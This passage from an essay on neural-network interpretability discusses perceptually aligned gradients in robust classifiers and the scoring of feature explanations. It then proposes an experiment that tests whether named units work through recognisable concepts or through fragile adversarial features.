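In the two-block pictures, the robust networks' gradients were easy to read and correctly showed what the networks used. Two other studies bear on whether this is a coincidence. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found that randomised smoothing produces recognisable gradients, as adversarial training does. Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust by combining its answers for many noisy copies of a picture. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks directly to have recognisable gradients, and the networks became significantly more robust.

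*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) offers an explanation. Realistic pictures make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and this part is called the data manifold. A change along the manifold turns one realistic picture into another, for example by making an ear more pointed, while a change off the manifold adds something like static. If a network responds less to changes off the manifold than to changes along it, its gradients must lie close to the manifold, so they look like realistic changes. Srinivas and Bordt found this pattern in networks made robust by three methods. They measured recognisability by similarity to the gradients of image-generating models, not by people's judgement.

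On this account, a gradient can become recognisable without the network responding more strongly to objects. Suppose a standard network's gradient has a realistic part of length 1, which lies along the manifold, and a part of length 10 at right angles to the manifold. The realistic part makes up about 1 per cent of the squared length, so the gradient looks like static. If robust training shrinks the other part to 0.1 but leaves the realistic part, and so the network's response to objects, unchanged, the realistic part makes up about 99 per cent and the gradient looks like an object.

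The recognisable gradient is still informative about the robust network, because that network has become less responsive to static. We can learn little from it about how the standard network uses fragile features. Some fragile features may lie along the manifold, since a feature that helps classify ordinary pictures has to vary among them, if only slightly.

### Interpretability scores and causal effects in language models

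*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) measured how selectively features in language models respond and how removing them affects the model's behaviour. The most selective features did not have the largest effects. Removing the features changed behaviour in the expected direction, but each contributed only a little to a code spread over many features. The paper also describes two other possible patterns. In one, features respond selectively but removing them has no effect. In the other, removing them has large effects, which the paper associates with features that the model does not also store elsewhere. That fits the redundancy found in image classifiers.

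The way researchers score names and explanations is also a problem. They often have a second model predict, from a written explanation, which words in a text will activate the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) trained a small model to do this, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same model trained without any explanations scored 0.438, 83 per cent as much, because the selected passages revealed much of the answer. The study did not find that this had ranked features wrongly, so the scores may still be useful for comparing them. But a high score alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good, and it doesn't measure whether the feature affects the network's output.

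Both studies concern text, so their numbers don't carry over to images, but the scoring problem could easily arise there too. If raters use the name "whiskers" to predict which photographs activate a unit, some of their success may come from how the researchers chose the photographs.

### Readable explanations and faithful ones

Ilyas and colleagues argued that as long as a model depends on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation that leaves out features the model uses is indeed incomplete. But their argument also assumes that people would find those features meaningless even after someone had isolated and enlarged them. If such a feature were faint whiskers, for example, an explanation could be both meaningful and faithful.

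Zhou and colleagues take the opposing view that individual units are worth interpreting, and their prediction test supports them. Menn and colleagues found that perturbing the object fooled networks more than perturbing the background, and they likewise took the visible content as a guide to the cause. These are good reasons to start with what people recognise, but they aren't enough to identify the cause of a flipped answer, because neither study changed the recognisable content while keeping the fragile content the same.

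Leavitt and Morcos recommend using such intuitions to form predictions that could turn out to be wrong. As an example, they take the vague claim that selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function. A much better version is that silencing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also includes a rival prediction, that silencing a combination of neurons which together represent curves will lower accuracy more.

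*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that newer methods based on interventions come closer to this standard, but their claims are still only weakly to moderately testable. Its requirements are a stable unit to intervene on, effects that researchers can predict, and clear criteria for success or failure. No experiment on non-robust features has yet met all of these requirements and also had independent raters name the features.

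### Changing the concept and the fragile part separately

Such an experiment would use a standard network, since that is where Ilyas and colleagues found non-robust features, and three separate sets of photographs.

1. **Choose the units.** On the first set, attack each unit directly within a stated limit and measure how far its correlation with the label falls. Select the most fragile units, along with robust and random ones from the same layer.
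2. **Name them.** Show raters photographs and computed images that excite each unit, without telling them which units are fragile. Other raters then use the names to predict which photographs in the second set excite the unit more, and a control group makes the same predictions without names.
3. **Change only the named concept.** In the third set, remove the named thing from some photographs and add it to others, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
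4. **Change only the fragile component.** Perturb the same photographs within the limit to flip the unit, but reject any perturbation in which raters can see a change to the named thing, even after enlargement.
5. **Compare the effects.** Measure the difference between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival. Then repeat each change while holding the unit at its original activation, to find out how much of the effect passes through it.

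The difference between two scores is a better measure than one score because adding the same function to every score doesn't change the difference. Holding the unit fixed matters because removing whiskers from a photograph also changes many other units. Suppose that removing them lowers the cat score by 2.0 relative to the dog score, but by 1.9 if the unit is held fixed, so only 0.1 of the effect passes through the unit. If the fragile change lowers the difference by 1.5, but by 0.3 with the unit fixed, then 1.2 passes through it. The raters would be right that the unit responds to whiskers, and the network would use whiskers, but an attack on this unit would work through something other than that use of whiskers.

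This subtraction is exact in the representation layer, where the final classifier adds up the activations. In earlier layers it is approximate, because later units can respond to combinations of changes.

The possible results for a fragile unit would mean different things:

| Effect through the unit of changing the concept | Effect through the unit of changing the fragile component | Likely interpretation |
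|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The network uses the named concept, and an attack probably has to alter it |
| Small | Large | The name describes something that accompanies what the network uses |
| Large | Large | The unit is a mixture |
| Small | Small | The network doesn't use the unit, or other units compensate for the change |

To distinguish the two explanations in the last row, researchers could repeat the test on groups of units that respond to the same thing.

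The hardest part would be separating the two kinds of change, because a program that erases whiskers may also alter fragile features in the fine texture around them. As a control, researchers could erase the whiskers and then restore them with the same program. The restored photograph would show the whiskers but still have most of the program's traces, so any remaining effect on the scores would probably come from those traces.

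The named concept may itself be the fragile component, as in the earlier example of whiskers faint enough for an attacker to erase. If so, the search in step 4 would find no perturbation that flips the unit and leaves the whiskers unchanged. That failure would support Kim and colleagues, provided the same search succeeded on units known to be mixtures.

The two sides could commit to predictions before anyone runs the test. If recognisable content explains how fragile units work, changing the named concept should strongly affect the network's answers through those units, and perturbations that leave the concept unchanged should have little effect through them. If the 2019 description is right, perturbations that leave the concept unchanged should still change the answers through those units, and raters shown the enlarged perturbations should do no better than chance at identifying their content.
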